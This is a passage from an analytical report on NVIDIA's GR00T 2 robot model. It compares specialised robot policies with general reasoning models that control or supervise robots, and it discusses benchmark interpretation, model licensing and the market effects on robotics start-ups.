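The ratings rank the policies in almost the same order as progress in the conventional test. Only the last two swap places, and their ratings are too close to show which is better. The success rates differ more between the tests. DreamZero succeeded more than twice as often in the conventional test, which used different tasks and a fresh scene each time. Even on a real robot, a success rate applies only to the set of tasks tested.

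These results also offer a small check on RoboLab, where π0.5 scores 28.0% and DreamZero 25.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On physical robots, DreamZero has a clear lead. GR00T N1.6 is well behind the other two in both tests.

GR00T 2 wasn't among the five policies, but its closest documented relative, DreamZero, beat both older GR00T models on physical robots, which is encouraging. DreamZero is a WAM and the older models are VLAs, so the result fits NVIDIA's reasons for changing the architecture. However, DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and N1.6 has 3 billion, so size may explain part of its lead.

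Adding it would take little time. At 23 attempts an hour, one station could make 350 attempts in about 15 hours, and Sandhu and colleagues found that the order of the policies settled after only 100 attempts each. They have also run the system on YAM arms, which MicroAGI uses for its cables. The automated grader would be less reliable for cable work. Its answers matched people's on 90.7% of the yes-or-no questions, but its mistakes tended to be false successes, particularly when the video didn't show clearly how far away an object was or whether two things were touching. It might therefore count a plug that stopped two millimetres short of its socket as a success.

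## General-purpose reasoning models as supervisors or substitutes

Besides grading videos of a robot's attempts, a reasoning model can choose the robot's movements itself or direct a policy, such as GR00T 2, that chooses them. If reasoning models can control robots well enough on their own, nobody needs a specialised robot model. If directing a policy works better, GR00T 2 becomes a component that general-purpose models use.

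### Direct control, programs and skill calls

In *direct control*, the reasoning model chooses every movement. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra does this on the simulated part of RoboDojo without any network trained on robot data. The model receives pictures from three cameras and the measured positions of both arms. It replies with a target position, orientation and jaw opening for either gripper. Ordinary planning software finds a path for the joints, the arm follows it, and the model receives new pictures and the distance by which the gripper missed its target. Researchers call the software between the model and the robot a *harness*.

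*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that asking Astra for gripper targets works better than asking it for joint angles. With the grey cable, for example, Astra might place the plug 3 centimetres in front of the left socket, detect that it is too high, lower it by 2 millimetres and push. The result makes sense because people describe scenes in terms closer to "2 millimetres lower" than to "joint four, minus 1.3 degrees".

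In *program writing*, the model writes code that moves the robot. A program for the cable could find the socket in the picture, approach it and push. If the plug stops short, the program could back off and try again up to three times. It runs without calling the model, so the robot doesn't wait for a response between movements. A developer can also read, correct and reuse the code.

NVIDIA's ASPIRE framework works this way. According to 智东西, it records what the robot saw, how it grasped and what it hit, works out why an attempt failed, changes the program and tests it again. It adds successful repairs to a library for later tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, reports that the recordings and the library together raised ASPIRE's average success from 14% to 62% on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark with altered versions of the LIBERO tasks.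 A search through alternative programs added another 10 points.

In *skill calling*, the reasoning model selects the next step and a trained policy generates the movements. SayCan, a 2022 system that Li and colleagues describe, chose skills by multiplying how well a skill fitted the instruction by how likely it was to work in the current situation. If the instruction is to plug in the cable and the gripper is empty, "insert the plug" might fit the instruction at 0.6 but have a 5% chance of working, for a score of 0.03. "Grasp the plug" might fit at 0.3 and have a 90% chance of working, for a score of 0.27, so the robot grasps the plug first.

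These approaches can overlap, since a program can call a learned skill. The reasoning model can also supervise much more closely. In one experiment in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the VLA π0.5 proposed movements and Astra reviewed and corrected them before the robot carried them out. This worked substantially better than letting either model act without that review, but the frequent reviews were expensive. Having Astra review longer sequences of movements was more cost-effective.

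### How a reasoning model uses GR00T 2

GR00T 2 has a skill-calling interface. Docca writes that AI agents can use it and supporting tools to run skills in sequence and recover from errors. Jim Fan demonstrated it in his CoRL keynote with a waste-sorting robot, using what 智东西 calls the "WAM API".

Astra first plans the sorting by identifying the objects on the table and working out where each should go. This takes general knowledge that GR00T 2 is unlikely to have learned from video of hands, such as the fact that a greasy pizza box may not belong with clean cardboard.

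Astra then gives GR00T 2 visual guidance for one object, and GR00T 2 controls the arm. 智东西 doesn't describe the form of this guidance, but it may resemble the visual markers that helped a YAM arm with short tasks. If so, this division of labour makes sense, because reasoning models are good at identifying the right object.

After the movement, the supervisor checks whether the bottle is in the bin. If it is, Astra moves on to the next object. If the gripper has dropped it, the supervisor can call the same skill again, give different guidance or use another tool. In the toy assembly that Fan showed, the robot fitted part of an aeroplane the wrong way round, and ASPIRE called a recovery program to deal with it.

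The supervisor can intervene while a skill is still running. In a chemistry demonstration, Astra monitored the work through a tool called WAM Edit and stepped in when it needed correcting. Intervening early matters for mistakes that are hard to undo, such as spilling a liquid.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle separates planning from movement unusually well. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 and five take 31. A policy trained to copy movements is unlikely to learn the right order, but a reasoning model can write it down at once. The policy then needs just one skill, moving the top disc from one peg to another. Even with a perfect plan and 95% success per move, a robot that never checks for errors such as a dropped disc would solve the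 three-disc puzzle 70% of the time and the five-disc puzzle only 20% of the time.

Google DeepMind divides the work similarly among its own models. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model, acts as the agent and plans tasks that the company says last several minutes. Separate VLAs produce the movements.

### The toy-assembly test

NVIDIA measured how much a supervisor helps by having a robot assemble three toys 100 times each. With a reasoning agent in charge, the robot completed the aeroplane 98 times and the tractor and car 97 times each, Antipov reports. With GR00T 2 working alone, it completed each toy between 71 and 84 times, according to 易.

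The supervisor therefore cut failures from between 16 and 29 per hundred to two or three. Chance can't explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the worst supervised result (97 successes in 100, about 92% to 99%) doesn't overlap with the interval for the best unsupervised one (84 in 100, about 76% to 90%).

Simple repetition could produce gains of this size. If the attempts were independent, retries would raise the success rates as follows:

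| GR00T 2 alone | With one retry | With two retries |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| 84% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

One retry would lift the best unsupervised result to about the level NVIDIA observed, and two would do the same for the worst.

In an assembly, the robot also doesn't have to start over after a mistake. Suppose a toy has four equally difficult steps and GR00T 2 completes the whole toy 71% of the time. Each step then succeeds about 92% of the time. If the supervisor allows one retry of each step, the chance of finishing the toy rises to 97.3%. Retrying steps is probably closer to what happened than retrying the whole toy, since 易 describes the supervisor dealing with a dropped part or an interruption and then continuing the job.

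Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but as with the funnel, real ones often aren't. A failed attempt can make the next one harder by pushing a part out of reach or bending a tab. Suppose one toy in ten has a part too tight for GR00T 2 ever to fit, and the robot succeeds 93.3% of the time with the rest. Its average success rate is still 84%, but one retry raises it only to 89.6%, and more retries can't raise it above 90%.

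NVIDIA's results suggest that few of the supervised robot's failures were of this hopeless kind. A good supervisor can also make failures less alike by having the robot turn the part round or clear the table before trying again, instead of repeating the same movement.

The calculations also assume perfect checking. Li and colleagues cite FailBench, a test of how well vision-language models judge whether a robot has succeeded. The best of thirteen systems scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. If a supervisor noticed 77% of failures, one retry would raise the success rate from 84% to only 94.3%. To reach 97%, the supervisor would have to notice about 97% of failures. It may also mistake a finished toy for a failure and tell the robot to take it apart.

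So either NVIDIA's supervisor judged these toys much better than the systems in FailBench judged their tasks, or it had several chances to catch each error. Both are plausible. A missing wheel is easier to see than a plug two millimetres short of its socket, so the 97% may not hold for cables.

The experiment lacks a comparison with a simpler supervisor. A fixed program could run each skill, compare the picture with one of the finished step, and repeat the skill if they differed. If that reached 95%, most of the gain would come from retrying, and a factory could avoid paying for a reasoning model. Neither 易 nor Antipov reports the time per toy, which also matters because going from 84 to 97 successes isn't worthwhile if every toy takes three times as long.

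### RoboTTT, a longer memory for the policy

Like GRAIL, RoboTTT is an NVIDIA finalist for CoRL's best paper awards. It gives the policy itself a longer memory, whereas a supervisor keeps track of a long job from outside the policy. Docca writes that RoboTTT lets a policy use a history of images and movements about a thousand times longer, without making each prediction slower.

Many policies use only the last few moments of observations as input. If a robot has to put two scoops of cereal in a bowl, the picture after one scoop looks much like the picture after two, so a policy with half a second of history can't determine whether the task is finished. A history a thousand times longer would cover more than eight minutes, easily enough to count the scoops.

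Keeping the delay constant is difficult because an ordinary transformer uses everything in its memory for each new calculation, so a longer memory means more work. "TTT" usually stands for test-time training, in which a network stores what it has seen by adjusting a small set of weights as it runs. That set stays the same size however long the network runs. If RoboTTT uses this technique, as its name suggests, that would explain why its predictions don't slow down.

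Memory helps reasoning models too. In the official RoboDojo harness, Astra kept only the pictures from its last two observations. When Wang and colleagues moved it to a system that kept every picture from the attempt, its Score rose from 29.7 to 34.7. But their system resends the whole history to the model at every decision, so a longer memory requires more computation.

RoboTTT and a supervisor solve different problems. A policy with a long memory can detect that a plug has already jammed twice at the same angle, but it still has to be trained how to respond. It also can't determine from memory alone which bin takes batteries. A supervisor can determine both, but takes several seconds. For jobs that mostly require counting or remembering where something went, a longer memory would be the simpler solution, and a developer could also combine it with a supervisor. Docca gives no success rates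 for RoboTTT, so its benefit on a physical robot is hard to compare with the toy-assembly result.

### The argument against specialised models

Fan's joke about winter reflects a serious argument:

1. A reasoning model can control a robot without any training on robot data.
2. On shared benchmarks, it already does better than the best specialised models.
3. It is improving faster than they are.
4. AI companies will pay for further improvement anyway, because the same models write code and do research.
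5. Its delay and price will fall far enough for ordinary robot work.
6. So a team that trains a specialised model is spending a great deal on something that a general-purpose model will soon do better.

Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team as its general-purpose AI models start running robots* that OpenAI has moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. At the start of the year, the researchers assumed that the best approach was to build on models such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which is close to the idea behind world action models. GPT-6 Astra's success with robots changed their minds. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

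That decision is a notable rejection of NVIDIA's approach, but OpenAI also had financial reasons for it. The company was under pressure to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter, and it had already dropped Sora to free computing power for its main products. It still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027.

It is now well established that reasoning models can control robots without robot training. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes Astra operating eight physical set-ups, including single and paired arms, dexterous hands and a humanoid. On the humanoid, Astra worked directly with a fast controller that handled balance and walking. This is awkward for NVIDIA, whose own design places a policy like GR00T 2 between the reasoning model and the fast controller.

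### Do the benchmark scores measure the same thing?

The claim that reasoning models do better on benchmarks needs more care, because "GPT-6 Astra's result on RoboDojo" could refer to scores ranging from 22.5% to 81.9%.

| System | Movement steps allowed | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, official harness | Standard | 22.5% | 29.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with demonstrations | Standard | about 27% | – |
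| WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview, a specialised model | Standard | 36.05% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, JustRUA harness | Standard | 43.3% | 50.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with demonstrations | Up to ten times standard | 81.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not reported | – | 64.9 (probably a Score) |

Astra achieved its 81.9% success rate with the extra steps, as well as notes and small programs it had written from the training demonstrations. Using the demonstrations is fair because specialised models also train on them, but the extra steps make the comparison unfair unless the specialised models get them too. The extra steps roughly tripled Astra's success rate, so it must have been about 27% under the standard step limit, below that of the best specialised model.

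Wang and colleagues show how much depends on the harness, the software around the model. Changing it while keeping the same model raised the Score from 29.7 to 50.3. Besides keeping the full history, they stopped each motion after 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds, so that Astra could look again before a bad movement went too far. They also added gripper readings and depth estimates, let the model run code to calculate 3D positions, and removed the limit of 100 decisions per attempt.

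Astra's final success rate of 43.3% is seven points above WorldScape's, but it comes from 111 attempts instead of the official 2,100. With so few attempts, luck alone could shift the rate by about nine points either way. The smaller test does seem representative, because the official harness scored 29.7 on it and 29.0 on the full test. Under the standard step limit, then, Astra is at least roughly level with the best specialised model.

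Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on the same day as GR00T 2, appears to be well ahead. 易 reports a RoboDojo result of 64.9% for Fable 5.2, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The article doesn't identify the metric, but the figures are probably Scores, because Astra's 29.8 is much closer to its official Score of 29.0 than to its success rate of 22.5%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the Score was between 4 and 11 points higher than the success rate. If the same gap applies to Fable 5.2, it would complete between 54% and 61% of its attempts, still far more than WorldScape's 36%.

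The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Astra is less reliable. Anthropic ran the test itself, and if Fable had a better harness than Astra did when it scored 29.8, part of the 35-point gap would come from the harness. With JustRUA's harness, Astra is less than 15 points behind. The jump from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is more informative if Anthropic tested both the same way. It supports the claim about faster improvement, although specialised models also nearly doubled their best success rate between September and December.

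The RoboLab figures are easier to compare because they are all success rates. According to 易, GPT-6 Astra with an agent harness completed 74.8% of its attempts in an NVIDIA study from October. On the public leaderboard, an agent called AMP1 completed 86.0%, and the best VLA completed 49.2%. Both agents lead the VLA by more than 25 points, which is too much for luck or small differences in set-up to explain.

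RoboLab favours reasoning models in one respect: it has no training set, so specialised models can't be trained on its tasks. GR00T 2's most impressive result, 95% after five demonstrations, depends on that kind of training. RoboLab shows which model copes best with a task nobody has demonstrated, so its results may not apply to a factory that can spend three minutes recording demonstrations.

Benchmarks can also put reasoning models at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one such system's failed attempts, about a quarter of which involved a condition for success that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A policy trained on demonstrations can learn an unwritten rule, such as letting go of the cup at the end, by copying. The official RoboDojo harness partly compensates for this by giving Astra a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores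 it.

### Fan's reply: speed, contact and cost

In his keynote, Fan didn't dispute that general-purpose models have become good at this. According to 智东西, he argued that they make robotics easier to enter and raise the limit of what robots can do. He said that "everything will become a skill" and that the important problem is how to build skills that a robot can easily learn from demonstrations and a reasoning model can easily steer.

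The best argument for keeping a specialised model is speed. In NVIDIA's RoboLab study, Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision. In that time, GR00T 2 Turbo could make about 150 predictions, and a part on a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 1.86 metres.

The benchmarks largely hide this weakness. RoboDojo limits control steps, not seconds, so the simulated scene pauses while the model reasons. Wang and colleagues deliberately report cost instead of time because they are measuring what the system can do, not deploying it. RoboDojo's 500-step limit allows about 20 seconds of movement, or 25 decisions at 0.8 seconds of motion each. If each decision took 18.56 seconds, the model would spend almost eight minutes reasoning.

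Slow thinking is a problem for supervisors too. Ten checks at 18.56 seconds each would add about three minutes to a four-minute truck assembly. A supervisor can avoid some of the delay by watching while the robot works, as Astra did in the chemistry demonstration. Checking that a wheel is in place should also be quicker than calculating where a gripper should go.

Contact is harder for reasoning models than most other parts of the job. Even with JustRUA's full harness, Astra scored 29.1 on RoboDojo's precision tasks and between 47 and 71 on the other four groups of tasks. When Wang and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from medium to high in an earlier configuration, its precision Score fell from 25.0 to 17.2, though there were so few attempts that the drop may be chance.

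This is what one would expect of a model that moves without touch feedback between looks, since a plug can catch and bend its latch within a fraction of a second. GR00T 2 does well at this kind of work after training for it. According to Antipov, it installed memory modules for NVIDIA's GB300 computers with 85% success using dexterous Sharpa hands, and reinforcement learning raised its success on three precise insertion tasks to between 88% and 96%. These tasks differ from RoboDojo's, so the gap between 29 and 96 doesn't measure the difference between the models. 易 also gives only an overall result for Fable 5.2, so it is unclear how well that model handles precise contact.

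Direct control is still very expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that one attempt with their best harness costs at least $12.53. With 43% of attempts successful, that is about $29 per completed task. An hour of continuous robot movement would cost at least $2,250, compared with a few cents of electricity to run a graphics card. The cost is high because the model reads several million tokens of text and images per attempt, nearly all of which it has already read at least once. A supervisor that acts only between skills would read far fewer.

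Prices for AI models have tended to fall quickly, so cost is probably the weakest of the three objections in the long run. At a hundredth of today's price, an hour would cost about $23, which some businesses would pay. Speed may also improve, but it has further to go. A hundredfold gain would cut each decision to 0.19 seconds, close to what GR00T 2 Turbo already achieves on a computer inside the robot.

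### Tests on physical robots

Results from physical robots support Fan more than the simulated ones do. In the eight set-ups of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra did particularly well at picking things up from a table, but it had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It sometimes moved a camera to get a better view before its next action, which surprised the researchers.

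The researchers found that their two main advantages in simulation were hard to reproduce on a real robot. Demonstrations are expensive to record. The robot also can't simply take ten times as many steps, because each failed attempt may break something, strain the hardware or take too long. The 81.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how Astra would do in a factory.

They also built a prototype benchmark in which the simulated world keeps running while the model reasons, so Astra's observations could be out of date by the time it acted on them. Astra also lost track of the side effects of its own actions, such as a refrigerator door it had left open. This kind of test is much closer to real work, and it would be useful to run GR00T 2 and Fable 5.2 on it.

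Anthropic has published videos of Fable 5.2 using a real robot to turn a Rubik's cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw, but 易 notes that it hasn't released systematic success rates. NVIDIA's toy assembly test is therefore unusual in reporting results from 100 attempts per task, with and without a reasoning model. It doesn't include a reasoning model controlling the arm alone. Adding that condition, with a time limit and a record of the cost, would be a far more direct test of the case against specialised models than another leaderboard.

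A robot with a supervisor still needs better skills. Fan's team is working on tasks of more than 20 steps, in which a humanoid walks and handles objects for three to five minutes or more. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. To finish 95% of such tasks without help, it would need a 99.7% success rate at each step. A supervisor can catch some errors, but a robot that falls while carrying a box may not be able to try again.

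Speed and contact are therefore strong reasons to keep a small, fast policy on the robot for now, with a reasoning model above it, but they don't guarantee a future for the companies that train such policies. Li and colleagues point out that once programs written by a reasoning model have passed their tests, they can generate successful recordings for training a policy. A slow, expensive model could work out overnight how to plug in the cable, and a fast one could learn from its successes by morning. The robot would still run a specialised model, but a robotics laboratory would need to do far less of the work of making it.

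## Partners, rivals and the terms of release

Start-ups that sell robot models now compete with the companies behind reasoning models and with NVIDIA, which plans to give GR00T 2 away. Some of these start-ups are also NVIDIA's partners. How much GR00T 2 threatens them depends partly on what NVIDIA releases and what the licence allows.

### Which partners use GR00T 2

Docca names 13 partners, including companies, two universities and a research group at Bosch. The announcement covers world action models, simulation tools, benchmarks and software agents, so a partner may be using any of these. The Robot Report highlights Ambi Robotics, FieldAI, Flexion, Skild AI and RLWRLD, and says the last three are "already using NVIDIA's latest technology", which could mean running GR00T 2 on a robot or training a policy in Isaac Lab.

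The uses below are more specific. Those for GR00T 2 come from Docca, and the two for Newton come from a March news item, *NVIDIA Newton 1.0 Ships GPU-Accelerated Physics for Industrial Robot Training* (Dicki, 2026).

| Company | NVIDIA product | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexuni | GR00T 2 | Handling laundry | Testing |
| Siemens | GR00T 2 | Various industrial jobs | Evaluation |
| Foxconn | GR00T 2 | Automating server factories | "Applying" it, extent unclear |
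| Skild AI | Newton | Training manipulation policies | Training in simulation |
| Samsung | Newton | Training manipulation policies | Training in simulation |

MicroAGI, with its cable project, is the fourth named user of GR00T 2, and Docca's wording doesn't indicate that any of the four has it in paid, routine operation. Foxconn may be the furthest along, since "applying" suggests more than an evaluation, but the word could also describe a single robot in a pilot project.

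Skild AI is the clearest case of a partner that uses NVIDIA's simulation tools while developing its own model. Its *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) describes the company's goal as a single model that can control any robot and do any task. Training such a model requires simulations of many robot bodies. According to NVIDIA, Newton accepts robot descriptions in several common file formats, so developers can import existing robots without rebuilding them. Skild's use of Newton therefore makes sense, but it isn't evidence for GR00T 2.

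Dexmate, a robot maker, seems to have yet another role in the announcement. Docca links Dexmate's name to a company post about coding agents that tackle robotics tasks. This is the program-writing approach, which doesn't require GR00T 2.

### How far a trial is from a deployment

Foxconn's work with servers illustrates why a promising test result may not be good enough for a production line. In NVIDIA's own experiments, GR00T 2 had an 85% success rate installing memory modules for GB300 computers. If a server needed eight modules and the robot had one try at each, it would complete only 27% of servers without a mistake (0.85⁸). Retries would help, but a bent connector could cost far more than the few seconds of labour saved.

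A factory also needs many more attempts to measure reliability than a laboratory needs to show that a method works. Suppose Foxconn would accept at most one failure in 1,000 insertions. Even if the robot never failed during the trial, the company would need about 3,000 attempts before it could be 95% confident of meeting that limit, because

0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 2,995

At one attempt a minute, this takes 50 hours, and a single failure would make the trial longer. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but in a real factory, parts and lighting change and grippers wear out.

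Nexuni's laundry trial is difficult for a different reason, which is that a shirt rarely starts in the same shape twice. But a badly folded shirt is easy to fold again, so laundry could be a practical early use even at success rates that would be unacceptable for servers.

Useful evidence of deployment for any of these companies would include the number of robots at work, the hours they ran and how often a person had to step in. A customer paying to expand the system after its trial would be even better evidence.

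### What "open" means for a robot model

NVIDIA calls GR00T 2 an open model. To a company that wants its robots to plug in cables, that could mean several things.

The *weights* let the company run the model on its own computers and train it further on its own recordings. The company also needs *code* to turn camera images into the right inputs, run the denoising steps and fine-tune the model. The *training data* would let it look for gaps in what the model learned, or pretrain a new model. The *licence* sets out what the company may legally do with all three. Some licences allow research but forbid commercial use. Under one of these, the company could test GR00T 2 on cables but not sell a cable-plugging robot that relied on it.

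NVIDIA had released these parts to very different degrees by early December:

| Part | Status for GR00T 2 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Planned for December |
| Code and instructions for adapting the model | Planned for December |
| Training data | 100,000 hours of human video public, out of about 436,500 hours in all |
| Licence, including commercial use | Not yet announced on 18 November |

The plan for December comes from 易, and Maldonado reported that the weights would arrive then but still had no licence.

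NVIDIA had probably not released the weights by 7 December. In *NVIDIA Open Models Invite Researchers to Break Ground Across Fields*, published that day, Liu (2026) described GR00T 2 as open but linked only to its research page. The same list linked another NVIDIA model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, to Hugging Face, where developers usually download models. This evidence is indirect, since a research page can have its own download link. NVIDIA still had more than three weeks to meet its target.

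The present tense in NVIDIA's publicity is therefore a little misleading. In a press release on 1 December, NVIDIA called GR00T 2 "an open frontier world action model", but developers probably could not download it yet. Other parts of the November announcement, such as Isaac Lab 3.0, were already available. Docca reports that developers downloaded EgoHand more than 40,000 times in the two weeks after its launch.

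Outside laboratories would also need the test settings to repeat NVIDIA's tests once the weights are public. *GR00T 2, открытые веса и главная проблема роботов* (Rob, 2026), an article by an AI agent on the site Eclibra, cites VLA-Eval, an independent testing framework in which one unrecorded setting can shift a model's success rate by up to 55 percentage points. An AI-written article is a weak source for the exact figure, but the figure is consistent with results on RoboDojo, where extra steps roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate. If a laboratory measured 60% where NVIDIA reported 95%, it would need NVIDIA's evaluation code to find out whether the model or the test caused the difference.

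### What earlier licences suggest

The licences for earlier GR00T models give some idea of what to expect. In 2025 a developer who wanted to put GR00T into industrial robots asked NVIDIA for help in a forum post, *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*. The code was under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use, but the weights were under a separate NVIDIA licence. The developer couldn't tell whether a product could include the weights.

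NVIDIA wrote in *EARLY ACCESS*, the forum post announcing GR00T N1.7, that the model's new licence supported production use and removed a barrier for developers who had been limited to research and prototypes.

The licensing of N1.7 still caused some confusion. On Hugging Face, hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?* that the model's GitHub page mentioned Apache 2.0, while its model card, which documents the weights, named the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement. Most likely, Apache 2.0 covers the code and NVIDIA's own licence covers the weights, as with the earlier model.

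For most companies the difference would matter less than it did in 2025, because both licences allow commercial use. NVIDIA states in its Open Model License Agreement that its models are "commercially usable" and that users may create and distribute derivative models. A version of N1.7 trained further to plug in cables would be one example. In the model card *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, NVIDIA describes its own derivative, which picks up and places apples with a Unitree G1, as ready for commercial use.

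"Ready for commercial use" means that commercial use is permitted, not that NVIDIA has shown the robot to be reliable enough for a particular factory or safe around its workers.

GR00T 2 will probably have similar terms. NVIDIA moved towards commercial use with N1.7, and it would have little reason to promote GR00T 2 to Foxconn and Siemens if they could never use it in production. This is only an inference from past practice, so a company planning a product should wait for the actual licence and keep a copy of the one that comes with the version it downloads. If it also wants to train on the human video, it should check the licence for that separately.

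### Why NVIDIA would give the model away

NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, and GR00T 2 creates uses for them. Developers can fine-tune it on an RTX 5090, run the Turbo version on the Jetson Thor computer inside a robot, and train it further in Isaac Lab on many GPUs. Rojas describes NVIDIA's October expansion of its robotics platform as an effort to get more industrial robot makers to use a single set of software.

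Hardware sales can pay for a free model. As a rough example, if the model cost $50 million to develop and each robot contained a $3,000 NVIDIA computer, revenue from about 17,000 robots would match the development cost. NVIDIA would have to sell more than that to cover the cost of making the computers, but it would also sell chips for training and simulation.

*GR00T N1*, a glossary page from the company Claru, compares the strategy to how NVIDIA handled CUDA, its software for programming its GPUs. NVIDIA made CUDA widely available, and it became the standard for GPU computing. CUDA programs are written for NVIDIA's chips, so CUDA's popularity helps sell them.

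NVIDIA's simulation tools give customers a stronger reason to buy its chips than its models do. Newton is built on Warp, which does its fast calculations on NVIDIA's GPUs, so a laboratory that trains policies in thousands of simulated scenes has a strong reason to buy those GPUs. Model weights are easier to move to other chips. NVIDIA distributes its apple-picking version of N1.7 in ONNX, a file format that software for many kinds of chip can read. A robot maker could try to run it on a competitor's computer, although it might run more slowly. If NVIDIA releases GR00T 2 in a similar form, the model alone won't tie users closely to its chips.

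Liu reports that at least 288 papers on physical AI at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, used NVIDIA technology. That figure includes any paper whose researchers used NVIDIA's GPUs, so it mainly reflects how widespread the chips already are in research, rather than the use of GR00T. It also suggests that NVIDIA doesn't need GR00T 2 to win researchers over. The company probably has more to gain from factories and warehouses that haven't yet chosen a computer for their robots.

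NVIDIA also invests in companies that use its products. According to The Robot Report, NVIDIA announced an investment in the South Korean start-up Point2 at a forum with the country's science ministry, and it plans to invest in RLWRLD, Motif Technologies and Upstage. NVIDIA already showcases RLWRLD as a partner.

This gives NVIDIA a reason to present RLWRLD's work favourably, and RLWRLD a reason to praise NVIDIA's tools. Their results could still be correct, but a success rate from RLWRLD would be less independent than one from a customer with no financial tie to NVIDIA. Upstage and Motif are better known for language models than for robots, so the investments look more like part of a wider push into South Korean AI than a reward for appearing at CoRL.

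### How free models help robot makers

易 argues that NVIDIA's free models and tools reduce robot makers' need to train a model from scratch. A company that makes robot arms may know very little about pretraining. Without a free model, it has to build one, which requires data on the scale of GR00T 2's 23,500 hours of teleoperation, or buy one from a company that may later raise its prices. With GR00T 2, it could start from a working model and spend its money on the jobs its customers want done.

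Control over data is another advantage. Briski, who is responsible for NVIDIA's open models, writes that organisations can customise such models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. This could matter to Foxconn as much as the price. Cameras in a server factory may record customers' unreleased products, and if Foxconn ran the model on its own computers, it wouldn't have to send those images to another company.

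A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. Suppose a factory has spent 50 hours testing a robot that inserts memory modules. If an outside provider updates the model, the factory may have to repeat the test. With its own copy of the weights, the factory can decide when to switch to a new version.

Some evidence from language models suggests that training on a company's own data is worthwhile. According to e-works' *NVIDIA 开放模型推动企业与行业前沿发展*, a Chinese version of NVIDIA's 1 December press release, partners including CrowdStrike and Microsoft report that training NVIDIA's open Nemotron models further on their own data improved accuracy by up to 60%. That figure is the best case, and the partners chose what to report. Robot data is also harder to collect than text. GR00T 2's gain from five demonstrations is more relevant, although the tasks were short.

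### How they squeeze start-ups

NVIDIA's free models seem to put start-ups that sell robot models at a serious disadvantage, because a start-up has to recover its training costs from customers, while NVIDIA can recover its own from chip sales. 易 describes these start-ups as caught between NVIDIA's free models and reasoning models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

How exposed a company is depends on what it sells:

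| Company | What it sells | Overlap with NVIDIA's open models |
|---|---|---|
| Ambi Robotics | Robots that sort parcels | Small: a better model could improve its robots |
| FieldAI | Software that guides mobile robots around work sites | Mainly with Alpamayo 2 Edge |
| Flexion | Control software for humanoids | Large |
| RLWRLD | Models for robots with dexterous hands | Large |
| Skild AI | A general model for many robots and tasks | Very large |

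Alpamayo 2 Edge is a bigger worry for FieldAI than GR00T 2. Liu describes it as a 2-billion-parameter vision-language-action (VLA) model that guides humanoids, four-legged robots and industrial vehicles, and reports that it ranks first on three benchmarks of spatial reasoning and navigation. Unlike GR00T 2, it was already available on 7 December.

Customers may still pay for a model when a free one is available. Suppose a start-up spends $50 million on training and expects 100 customers, so each must pay $500,000 to cover that cost. One customer has 25 robots, each of which handles 1,000 parts a day, 250 days a year. The free model succeeds 95% of the time and the start-up's model 99%, which means 40 fewer failures per robot per day. If each failure costs $2 in staff time, the customer saves $20,000 per robot per year, or $500,000 for all 25, and recovers what it paid in one year.

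If NVIDIA's next free model reaches 98%, the start-up's advantage would shrink to 10 failures per robot per day, and its model would save the customer only $125,000 a year. It would take four years to pay for itself, and the free model may have caught up by then. 易 makes the same point more generally, that a scarce technical ability may soon become standard.

According to 易, start-ups can best defend themselves with data from real workplaces, experience adapting models to particular hardware, and a record of working systems. These are harder for NVIDIA to give away, because they depend on access to customers and a lot of engineering for each site. Much of the remaining work is in touch sensing, control of contact forces and recovery from errors. Ambi, for instance, could learn from parcels that tear, slide or arrive without a readable label, which might be rare in a larger general dataset.

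A start-up could also build on GR00T 2 instead of competing with it. It would skip the $50 million of pretraining, train the free model further for one industry and sell the result with support. If the extra training cost $2 million, 100 customers could cover it by paying $20,000 each. But this depends on the licence. If GR00T 2 has the same terms as N1.7, start-ups can distribute derivative models commercially. If NVIDIA restricts commercial use, only NVIDIA or companies it chooses could sell products based on the model.

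Free models are therefore likely to shift business away from start-ups whose main product is a general model and towards those that get robots to do one job reliably. That is good for most robot makers, but it also leaves more of them dependent on NVIDIA for the next general model. NVIDIA could stop releasing new models or change the terms. Companies that already have the weights could keep using them under their licence, but their robots would gradually fall behind those running newer models.

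### Access to Google's and Runway's models

Google has chosen a more closed approach. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains how developers could get each of the three models that Google DeepMind introduced in July:

| Model | What it does | Access in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Plans tasks, checks progress and directs other models | Google AI Studio, with a private preview for business customers |
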